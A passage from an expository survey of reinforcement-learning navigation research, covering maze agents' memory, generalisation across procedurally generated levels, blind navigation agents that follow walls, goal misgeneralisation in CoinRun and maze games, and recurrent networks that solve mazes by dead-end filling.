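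Even the agents that did return faster may have learned something narrow. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reinterprets these experiments as learning within the episode. After slow training over many episodes, the recurrent network can learn a new goal position in one visit. The paper's example agent takes about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. The agent does use memory, but if the walls are fixed and the goal is in one of four arms, it only has to remember which arm. It can store everything else about the maze in its weights.

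Mirowski and colleagues expected their best agents to struggle in mazes newly generated by a program, because the agents' recurrent layers could not store enough information.

### The same agent on unseen maps

Two years later, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Purdue University ran that test in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018). They used a simplified version of the agent that predicts both depth and loops. It received the current image, its last action and its last reward, but no longer its velocity. They generated 1,100 random mazes, trained the agent on up to 1,000 and kept 100 for testing. They also covered the walls in random textures and gave the agent a small penalty for touching them, to discourage it from moving along the walls.

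Their experiments have five stages, which make more and more of the task random.

| Start | Goal | Map | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | One memorised route |
| Random | Fixed | Fixed | A memorised route from every place |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | Memory of where the goal is |
| Random | Random | Fixed | Memory of the goal, and its own position |
| Random | Random | Random | All of this on a map it must learn as it goes |

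To find out whether the agent uses what it has seen, Dhiman and colleagues compare the first search with the later ones. If the agent reaches the goal $N$ times in an episode, at steps $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_N$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\tau_1}{(\tau_N - \tau_1)/(N-1)} = \frac{(N-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_N - \tau_1}.$$

For example, an agent that reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 has a ratio of 3, because its first search took 300 steps and its later ones took 100 each. A ratio near 1 means that finding the goal once did not help the agent find it again faster. The measure is useful only if the goal's position is new in each episode, since an agent that memorised the position in training will be fast from the start. A second measure, *distance-inefficiency*, divides the distance the agent travels after its first find by the approximate length of the shortest routes. An agent that always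 takes the shortest route scores about 1.

The ratio has a slight upward bias when averaged over episodes. Suppose an agent with no memory finds the goal twice, once in 100 steps and once in 200, with either search equally likely to come first. The ratio is then either 0.5 or 2, so it averages 1.25. An average slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of memory, and an average close to 1 is fairly strong evidence against it.

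With a fixed map and goal, the agent took nearly the shortest route. When the goal moved but the map stayed the same, the average ratio was above 1, so the agent made some use of what it had found. Its routes were still longer than necessary. On unseen maps, Dhiman and colleagues found no measurable use of map information.

Some of what the agent learned still carried over to unseen maps. Its reward on them rose when the number of training maps went from 10 to 100, then levelled off at 500 and 1,000. Removing the random textures or the apples at test time made no significant difference. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agent learned an average exploration strategy, for which 100 maps provide enough variety. It could explore an unfamiliar maze reasonably well, but it kept wandering after it found the goal.

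They then tested the agent trained on 1,000 maps on two very simple maps, each with just two routes to the goal. On a square circuit, it took the shorter route 50.4% of the time, about what chance would give. It set off in whichever direction it was facing. On the other map, which had a junction where the choice didn't depend on the agent's starting direction, it took the shorter route 42.6% of the time. That second figure is uncertain by 35.1 percentage points either way, so it rules out very little by itself.

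Dhiman and colleagues also tested the agent trained on 1,000 maps on ten of those same maps, and its ratio was close to 1 there too. Agents trained on just one of the ten had done better. Judging by these measures, training on many maps never produced the skill, rather than producing one that failed to carry over to new maps. Kirk and colleagues warn about such cases, where a small generalisation gap hides poor performance in both training and new environments.

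### Agents that learned to reuse a search

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) showed in *RL²* that a recurrent agent can learn to use what it finds in an unfamiliar maze. They did this two years before the retest, in smaller mazes, by treating the agent's learning procedure as something to be learned. The agent gets two episodes in the same maze, with the target in the same place, and keeps its memory from one to the next. Training maximises the total reward over both episodes, so the agent benefits from exploring well in the first if this raises its reward in the second. Memorising one layout is not enough because the maze changes after every pair of episodes.

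The agent trained on 1,000 random mazes of 5 by 5 cells and was tested on 1,000 others. The average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. In mazes of 9 by 9 cells, a size it had never trained on, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. The second path was no longer than the first in 92% of the small mazes and 71% of the large ones.

The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and explored the maze again. When Duan and colleagues gave it five episodes per maze instead of two, its paths in episodes three to five were slightly longer than in the second, even though it had more experience of the maze. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly between runs.

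The task may be easier than it appears. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017), which reused the task, describes both the start and the target as fixed within each pair of episodes. An agent could then do well in the second episode by repeating its first route without the detours, which applies the argument against loops given at the beginning. It would not need a map that worked from other starting points.

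Later experiments moved the agent to a random start each time it reached the reward. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* (2022), an RL² agent trained on 8 by 8 mazes still generalised at least partially to other sizes between 4 by 4 and 12 by 12. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports that recurrent agents in random 10 by 10 mazes also take shorter paths after first finding the goal, but that networks without gating, which controls what a recurrent network keeps, rarely do. So recurrent agents don't depend entirely on replaying a route, although the extent of their memory depends on the network and the training.

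### A network with a place for the map

A designer can also build a map into the network. In *Neural SLAM*, Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2017) gave their agent an external memory arranged as a grid, which it reads and writes as it moves. After each action, the network shifts its position estimate by the movement it has just made, compares its sensor readings with the grid, corrects the estimate, and updates the grid. It learns to compare and write through reinforcement learning, without loop labels, but it is given its position at the start of each episode.

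The task was to explore an entire grid world with a short-range sensor and no goal to return to. Zhang and colleagues trained the agent on worlds from 8 by 8 to 12 by 12, then tested it on 50 worlds of 16 by 16. It finished exploring 46 of them within the limit of 750 steps, and took 175 steps on average. An agent very similar to the one in the DeepMind mazes finished exploring 5.

This is good evidence that the Neural SLAM agent can handle larger worlds than it trained on. It is much weaker evidence for comparing the designs, because the DeepMind-style agent had failed to learn even the first and easiest set of training worlds. That failure could explain its poor score on large worlds, so the score is little evidence of how a successfully trained agent of that kind would handle a change of size.

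A more informative comparison used an agent that had the external memory but lacked the step that shifts the position estimate. This agent learned the easiest worlds faster than one with no external memory, but it adapted to the harder worlds more slowly than the full version and did not learn to use the memory properly to guide its exploration. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the easy worlds required little memory, so training on them first did little to teach the agent how to use it.

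### Why the retested agent failed

The simplest explanation for the result on unseen maps, that the agent had seen too few maps, does not fit well with the levelling-off after 100 maps or the failure on maps from the training set. Duan and colleagues also used 1,000 training mazes, and their agent did learn to reuse a search.

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, provide further evidence against it. They used the same 3D simulator, with randomly generated layouts of several rooms, and moved the agent to a new random start each time it reached the goal. A well-tuned recurrent agent did not get faster at returning to the goal, even though it had trained on varied layouts. Neither did an agent with a large external memory when reward alone trained it to decide what to store.

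Their own agent, MERLIN, did get faster with each visit. It learns to compress what it senses into short descriptions from which it can reconstruct the scene and predict future reward. It saves these descriptions in memory for its policy to read. In the larger environments, it reached the goal more than twice as often per episode as the other two agents. The comparison with the external-memory agent suggests that an agent needs both room to store a map and a training signal for learning what to store.

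Reward is a poor signal for this partly because of how these networks train. To save computation, the training algorithm traces success or failure back to its causes over only a limited window of time. In the DeepMind mazes, this window was 50 to 100 steps. That is about three to seven seconds at 15 decisions a second, the rate Wayne and colleagues used in the same simulator, but agents in the large maze took 15 seconds or more to find the goal. Training could therefore seldom connect a quick return to the goal with what the agent had stored on its first visit. MERLIN's window was only 1.3 seconds, but learning to make predictions trained it to store useful information at once. Loop prediction also adds a training signal beyond reward, but the answer is a single yes or no, which an agent can often get right without having learned how to get anywhere.

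Too little training time, as opposed to too few maps, is harder to rule out. When Mirowski and colleagues trained the simple recurrent agent for twice as long in the large maze with a moving goal, its score rose from 57 to 90. Spreading the same amount of training over 1,000 maps might leave an agent short of practice on all of them. Duan and colleagues blame the training algorithm for their agent's lapses. On a simpler task, choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, their network fell short of a near-optimal strategy when trained by reward, but matched it when trained to imitate that strategy. At least on that task, the network was capable of the strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports similar evidence from 20-by-20 mazes, which RL² solved only sporadically, while a variant that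 gives exploration more credit during training solved many.

The architecture also matters. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* used the same algorithm to train two networks on the RL² mazes, one recurrent and one that used attention to look back directly at earlier moments. In the large mazes, the recurrent agent's second search was 16% shorter than its first, while the attention-based agent's was 25% shorter. The recurrent agent could still carry some information about an unfamiliar maze from one episode to the next, and later recurrent agents learned to navigate whole houses they had never seen. So some recurrent networks can keep a map, although the one in the retest may have been too limited for its mazes.

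The agent may have recognised loops on the new maps but had no useful response to them. That would fit the result from the large DeepMind maze, where good loop prediction did not come with a faster return. But Dhiman and colleagues don't report how accurately their agent predicted loops on unseen maps, and without the velocity input it may have predicted them badly. Its behaviour would look much the same whether it failed to recognise a loop or recognised it and carried on.

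Two more measurements would help to tell these apart: the F1 score on the 100 unseen maps, together with the share of steps that were loop closures, and the performance of an agent given the correct loop label as an input. If the label helped, the agent could already respond to loops and only failed to recognise them. If the label made no difference even after further training, the agent was probably missing some other information, perhaps the location of the goal. *Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021) moved the training signal towards goal location by having agents predict the direction and distance of the next object they need, provided they have already seen it during the episode.

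## Varied training environments and wall-following in blind agents, 2018 to 2023

The 2018 maze agents that made no use of new maps had trained on at most 1,000 maps. Later that year, researchers at OpenAI measured how the number of training levels affects an agent's success on unfamiliar levels.

### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a platform game called CoinRun to measure how well agents generalize. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching obstacles, some of which move. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could choose which levels an agent trained on and then test it on others from the same program.

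They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a practically unlimited supply, of which it met about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with fewer levels played each one more often. They also ran the experiment on random mazes of 3 to 25 cells a side, where a recurrent agent saw only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it. These are the percentages of levels solved:

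| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of new ones. With 8,000 training levels, the gap was under one point. Closing the gap took far more levels in mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agent still did 24 points worse on new ones, and the gap closed only between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes. Dhiman and colleagues had seen no further gain beyond 100 maps, but their agent hadn't learned to use maps even in training. The maze task here was also easier than theirs in one respect, because the agent had to reach the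 goal only once and never had to remember the goal's location.

Results from a third game suggest why variety changes what an agent learns. The game scatters several coins over a larger level, so the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Agents with 100 training levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4, while the score on new levels rose to 8.9. With unlimited levels, both rose to about 16. Each added level gives an agent more to memorise, whereas a general skill takes about the same effort to learn however many levels there are, and it also helps with the rest of the training set. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise in training scores to general skills, which an agent can learn on the easier levels and use on the harder ones.

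Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones during training on 500 CoinRun levels also improved its success on new levels, by more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting tried in the same study. Perhaps a memorised sequence of moves is of little use when random moves keep interrupting it, though the study didn't test this explanation.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to the sixteen games of Procgen. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, the levels came in a fixed order, and each episode began at level one and advanced only when the agent succeeded. The agent could have reached any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth. In most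 games it became competent at the first several levels, and its training score improved steadily. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Scores like these can show that an agent learned something general from varied training, but not what it learned. An agent that sees the whole screen could be using almost anything on it. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) narrowed the possibilities in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* by training agents that could not see, hear or touch.

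Their agents had to walk to a point in a house, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. The houses were 3D scans of real buildings, 483 for training and 18 others for testing. At each step the agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It knew the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its last action. It used a recurrent network for memory, and each episode lasted up to 2,000 steps. In training, the reward for each step was the amount by which it shortened the walkable route to the goal, minus 0.001, and the agent got a bonus of 2.5 for stopping in the right place. Walls and collisions affected the reward only through the length of the route.

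In the unseen houses, the blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. To measure how direct their paths were, Wijmans and colleagues used a standard score called SPL (success weighted by path length). If $d_i$ is the length of the shortest route in episode $i$, $l_i$ is the length of the agent's path, and $S_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\,l_i)}.$$

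An agent that reaches its goal by walking 16 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 62.5% on success weighted by path length (SPL) for that episode. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, had a similar success rate but an SPL of 83.0%.

A better comparison is with a hand-written rule for a robot that also senses only its own position. The *Bug algorithm*, which its inventors modelled on insects, heads straight for the goal. When it hits a wall, it follows the wall until it has got round, then heads for the goal again. At each wall it has to turn left or right without information about which way is shorter. Wijmans and colleagues gave their version the better direction every time. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was only 46%.

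The trained agents took shorter paths than the Bug algorithm, a good general heuristic, even though it had inside information. One likely reason is that the agents had walked through hundreds of houses, while the Bug algorithm contains no knowledge of houses. Wijmans and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained a network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. Where an agent had walked along one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as if the agent were in a corridor.

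### Following walls and noticing collisions

The blind agents also followed walls, staying close to one for most of each episode, even though the reward favours short paths and a path along the walls is usually longer than one across the room. An agent that cannot see learns where obstacles are only by bumping into them, and a wall it has already found is a fairly dependable guide to where it can walk next.

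To follow a wall, an agent has to notice when it hits one. These agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when they tried to move forward and their position changed by less than 25 centimetres. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from the network's memory whether the last action had caused a collision, and it was right 98% of the time. When they penalised the probe for using many neurons, it was still right 96% of the time with only 10 of the 3,072 values in the memory. The activity of those ten values fell into four clusters, one for collisions, one for successful forward moves, and two for turns.

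The paper compares the 98% with the 50% that guessing would achieve, which is easy to beat unless collisions happen about half the time. A probe can also find information that the policy ignores, but it would be odd for training to concentrate collision information in so few neurons if the policy didn't use it.

The collision neurons also offer evidence on whether an agent can learn a portable description of its surroundings through training alone, a question the research on options left open. Konidaris and Barto chose sensors whose readings meant the same thing in every room. A failed attempt to move likewise means the same thing in every house, but here nobody chose that signal for the agent. It learned to detect collisions during training from raw coordinates, which have no such fixed meaning. Because the detector works in any house, it can trigger a response that also works in any house,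 provided that walls stay where they are and there is a way round them.

### What the agents remember

An agent with a very short memory could follow a wall. Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the blind agents' memory went by erasing it and rebuilding it from only the last $k$ observations. With $k=1$, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

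In this test, the agent has to continue from a history that it might not have produced itself, so Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed memory length from the outset. These did better than the truncated ones, but even with a memory of 256 steps, the longest they could train, they did not match the agents with unlimited memory. The unlimited agents had also trained on stretches of only 256 steps at a time, so a short training window, which may have held back the earlier maze agents, doesn't always prevent a network from learning to remember for longer. The blind agents had the advantage of a reward at every step, while the maze agents were rewarded only when they reached a piece of fruit or the goal.

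In a second experiment, the researchers transferred memory from one blind agent to another. The first agent walked from start to goal. A second agent, trained separately for this purpose, then began at the same start with the first agent's final memory. Its SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent, but that difference overstates the benefit because the second agent attempted only the episodes in which the first had succeeded. For a fairer baseline, the researchers used two controls, one that began with an empty memory and one that began with the memory of an untrained network they had moved along the same path. The agent with the real memory scored about 13 points of SPL higher than both. The memory was equally useful for walking back from the goal to the start.

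Much of the gain came from leaving out detours. The researchers hand-marked every stretch of path that roughly formed a loop in 216 episodes. They found at least one loop in 62% of the episodes, with an average length of 101 steps, or about 8 metres. The second agent skipped these loops far more often than the controls did. It also crossed floor that the first agent had never touched, for example by cutting diagonally through a room where the first had gone round two sides.

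The original agent's memory seems to have dropped the detours before the second agent received it. When Wijmans and colleagues trained networks to read past positions out of the memory, the networks made larger errors for positions on a detour than for positions on the rest of the path. The agent thus does something like the cut-out argument for shortest paths. This is different from the rule of trying another door on returning to a place. It improves the record of a route that the agent has already walked, and it doesn't get the agent out of a loop while it is in one. (The errors might also mean that the memory stores detours in a form that the networks could not read.)

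Agents trained with sight don't clearly develop the same kind of memory as blind agents. Floor plans decoded from the memory of an agent with a depth camera were more accurate than those from an untrained network on one measure and slightly less accurate on another. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution.

### The agent trained in one house

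The paper's most informative experiment is a small control in an appendix. Wijmans and colleagues kept the same network, training algorithm and kind of reward, but trained a separate agent in each of three houses. They also gave each agent fixed coordinates, so that a given pair of numbers always referred to the same spot in its house.

These agents learned the shortest routes through their training houses instead of learning to follow walls. They reached a 100% success rate and 99% SPL in those houses, but their success rate in new houses was 0%.

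The agent trained in one house could still read its coordinates accurately, move and turn in a new one. It failed because it moved as if the walls were where they had been before. It had the same network as the other agents, so it was equally capable of learning to follow walls, but it had no reason to because doing so would have made its paths longer in the training house. A comparison in that house alone would have favoured the agent that memorised the layout. The robot zookeeper's choice between peeking and reading maps is the same kind of choice, and here it occurs in an actual trained network.

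Why does memorising stop paying when the coordinates change? Let $x$ be the agent's true position in the house, and let $u$ be the position it reads from its sensor. In the main experiment, each episode's coordinates start from wherever the agent happens to begin and whichever way it happens to face. If it begins at $x_0$, and $R$ is the rotation for its starting direction, then

$$x = x_0 + R\,u.$$

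With fixed coordinates, $x_0$ and $R$ never change, so the reading $u$ identifies the place. The agent can learn "at this reading, with this goal, turn left", and every episode in the house will reinforce it. When $x_0$ and $R$ change every episode, the same reading may correspond to the kitchen in one episode and the end of a hallway in the next, even in the same house. Turning left at that reading then earns reward in some episodes and loses it in others, so over many episodes the training updates roughly cancel. Training strengthens the rule "after a bump, turn and keep to the wall" because it earns reward in most episodes.

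An agent could still memorise the houses if it first worked out where it was. A sighted agent could do that by looking around, but a blind one would have to recognise the place from its pattern of bumps. The agents in the invisible mazes of Zisselman and colleagues seem to have done this with 128 mazes, but here there would be far more possibilities to search. A floor of 100 square metres has 1,600 25-centimetre squares, and the agent can face in 36 directions, ten degrees apart. That gives 57,600 possible starts in a single house and some 28 million in 483 houses of that size. By the time a blind agent had narrowed these down, it would often have reached the goal by following walls.

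A serious weakness of the control is that it changes both the number of houses and the coordinate system, so it can't show which change prevented wall-following. Two more agents would help, one trained in a single house with new coordinates in every episode and one trained in many houses with fixed coordinates. If the argument above is right, the first should have trouble memorising routes and might learn to follow walls even in one house. The second is harder to predict, because its start and goal coordinates might reveal which house it is in, and it could then memorise routes.

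Even so, the experiment shows more directly than any generalisation gap how training conditions affect which routine an agent learns. The network was able to learn either a routine specific to one place or one that works in many. Varied houses and shifting coordinates removed the advantage of the place-specific routine, so the agent learned the more general one.

### When the skill transfers and the target does not

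Varied levels can still share a feature. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, in both training and testing. An agent that ran right and ignored the coin would have scored as well on new levels as one that looked for the coin, so even a 98% success rate did not show which behavior the agent had learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with a coin at the end of each, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new environment but uses it to pursue the wrong target. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

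The agents picked up the coin somewhat more often than they would have by accident, but further tests suggest that they had mainly learned to move right. The training algorithm has two parts, a policy and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood at the wall at the end of the level, and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right, away from the position the critic rated highest. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

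Mazes gave similar results. In one version, the agent was a mouse, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. The agent learned to solve new mazes, but it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line at a random location. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape during training, so neither choice is really a mistake.

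In a third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in its inventory display in the corner of the screen. The agent could still recognise and reach keys, but collecting them all was a good heuristic only when keys were scarce.

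### Which variety, and how much

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin. The previous 100,000 levels had varied almost everything except the coin's position at the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere in a new one. The mouse was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a growing region around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

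*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns in every maze lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Since training never finds exactly the best policy, suppose it may stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at the policy that ignores the cheese. For example, with exceptions in 1% of mazes, a policy within 0.02 of the best average return could be one that has never learned about cheese. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which policy is easier for the network to learn,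 and in CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels were evidently enough to make a large difference.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the best possible return in a level minus the agent's actual return. A second program finds levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high where the cheese is away from the corner, so it soon trains on many such mazes and the loss is no longer hidden in the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than random selection, though they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong target. The guarantee covers only levels that the generator can make, so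 choosing among levels won't help if none of them moves the cheese.

The frequency of an exception also affects how long the agent takes to learn from it. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in one small maze with a shortcut that was open in some episodes and closed in others. All the agents quickly learned the long way round. Those trained with the shortcut open in at least 30% of episodes ended up using it nearly every time it was open, while those trained with it open in 10% used it only about half the time. Liu and Borisyuk think the 10% group might have caught up with more training. The experiment did not test transfer to new mazes, but it suggests that the 2% in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

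The order of training matters as well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, in mazes that were new in every episode. Most agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. If every object is given a score for each agent, the agent prefers the higher-scoring object in about 90% of the pairs not used to work out the scores.

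Agents trained to reach one object and then another still favoured the colour or shape of the first, even if the second didn't share it. If the two objects had a feature in common, the agents came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about whatever was new in the second object. Training on a red cross and then a red ring may therefore produce different preferences from training in the opposite order. Brown and Young also found that shape usually guided the agents more than colour did, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues chose colour over shape. Both studies used networks that process images in broadly similar ways, so it would be unwise to predict an agent's choice from a general rule about which features networks prefer.

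New layouts from a single generator may also be too similar. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained simulated wheeled robots with a laser scanner on four kinds of map: open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, corridors that meet at irregular angles, and layouts that a program assembles from tiles, including warehouses and caverns. Every robot had the same amount of training and a steady supply of new maps. One group trained on all four kinds. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new maps of each kind on which the robot reached its goal.

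| Training maps | Open | Maze | Corridors | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Corridors | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The robots trained in open space almost never failed on new maps of that kind, so testing them only there would have suggested that they generalised very well. In mazes, they drove straight at the goal and hit a wall. Training on all four kinds of map reduced performance very little, even though these robots spent only a quarter of their time on each. Among the other robots, those trained on tiles, the most varied generator, did best on average.

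Training in the harder environment didn't prepare robots for the easier one either. Robots trained in mazes had learned to drive at a speed that worked well in corridors. In open space, that habit made them overshoot the goal and then loop around it until time ran out.

Training on more varied maps didn't prevent another kind of loop. The robots in the table had no memory beyond their last three sensor readings, taken a tenth of a second apart. Jestel and colleagues put one of these robots, trained on all four kinds of map, in a real maze-like arena. It drove into a dead end, came out, headed for the goal again and drove back into the same dead end. A robot with a recurrent network entered the dead end once, briefly looked into another, and then drove to the goal. That comparison rests on individual runs, and the two robots had also been trained with somewhat different rewards. In simulation,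 where the rewards were the same, a recurrent network raised the success rate in mazes from 70.3% to 81.0%.

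## Maze-solving networks that learned to fill in dead ends, 2021 to 2025

The agents and robots described so far had to discover each maze by moving through it. From 2021, other researchers gave networks the whole maze at once, as a picture with the start and goal marked, and trained them to produce a second picture in which only the route is white. The training program shows the network tens of thousands of mazes with their solutions and corrects its output pixel by pixel, without using rewards.

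Such a network has no policy and does not move through the maze, but it is unusually easy to test whether it uses a particular heuristic. It gives an answer for every square, so a researcher can run a suspected rule on the same maze and compare the two sets of answers. The most useful comparisons are on mazes where the rule gives a wrong answer, because a network that solves mazes some other way is unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes.

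### Repeating one learned step

An ordinary image network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. The maze networks instead apply one small block of layers repeatedly. They are recurrent, like the agents with memory, but their internal state carries over between rounds of computation on the same picture. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared recurrent networks with ordinary ones of equal depth and found almost the same accuracy on mazes of the size used in training. The advantage of recurrence is that a user can repeat the block more times on a larger maze without further training.

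Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, took up the idea that a network could solve larger mazes by running for longer, just as a person who has learned to solve small mazes can solve larger ones by spending more time. Early networks trained on 9×9 mazes could solve 13×13 ones. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, considered that modest. They found that a network's answers often deteriorated when it ran for many more rounds than in training, a problem they call *overthinking*.

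They made two changes. Let $x$ be the picture, $\phi_k$ the internal state after $k$ rounds, $r$ the repeated block, and $h$ the final layers that turn the state into an answer. Then

$$\phi_k = r(\phi_{k-1}, x), \qquad \text{answer} = h(\phi_m).$$

The first change was to include $x$ in every round, so that the network always has the maze as input. The second was a new training procedure, which runs the network for a random number of rounds and then trains it to reach the solution within a random number of further rounds, with at most 30 in total. This procedure favours a step that helps in any round over one that helps only in a specific round, such as the fifth.

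With both changes, networks trained only on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. Without the new training procedure they solved 83%, and without the repeated input they failed. On 100 mazes of 201×201, the improved network got 74 exactly right, and its solutions to 20 of the other 26 had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show it solving an 801×801 maze in 20,000 rounds.

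Larger mazes need more rounds because each of the block's five layers combines a pixel only with its immediate neighbours. Each square of the maze is two pixels wide, so information can travel at most two and a half squares per round, or 75 squares in 30 rounds. No route through a 9×9 maze is that long, but many routes through a 99×99 maze are far longer.

Bansal and colleagues also replaced the network's internal state with zeros after it had solved a maze, and it solved the maze again. When they inserted the state from a different maze, the network went back to solving the maze in its input image. So the step it had learned didn't depend on a particular starting state or on counting rounds, and it has to be independent of both to work for thousands of rounds instead of thirty.

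### Filling in dead ends

One simple procedure with these properties is *dead-end filling*. Find every square that has only one open neighbour, other than the start and the goal, and fill it in as if it were wall. This may create new dead ends, so repeat until there are none left. Here is a small maze with start S and goal G, where lines show which squares connect:

```
        H
        |
E - D   F - I
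    |   |
S - A - B - C - G
```

In the first round, the procedure fills E, H and I because each has only one open neighbour. This leaves D connected only to A and F connected only to B, so the second round fills both. Every remaining square between S and G then has two open neighbours, so the procedure stops, and the route is S-A-B-C-G.

Whether to fill in a square depends only on which of its neighbours are still open, so a local block can carry out the procedure, and a larger maze just takes more rounds. The procedure works without measuring distances or comparing routes because a maze without loops has only one route between any two places.

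With the wall between D and F open, the first round still fills E, H and I. But D still connects to A and F, and F still connects to D and B. No square has just one open neighbour, so the procedure stops and leaves the whole ring A-D-F-B along with the rest of the route. A ring at the end of a side branch would also survive, as would the corridor leading to it, so a single loop anywhere in the maze makes the answer wrong.

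The recognition step is finding a dead end, a square with one open neighbour, and the response is filling it in. The assumption is that the maze has no loops, which was true of the mazes Bansal and colleagues used for training.

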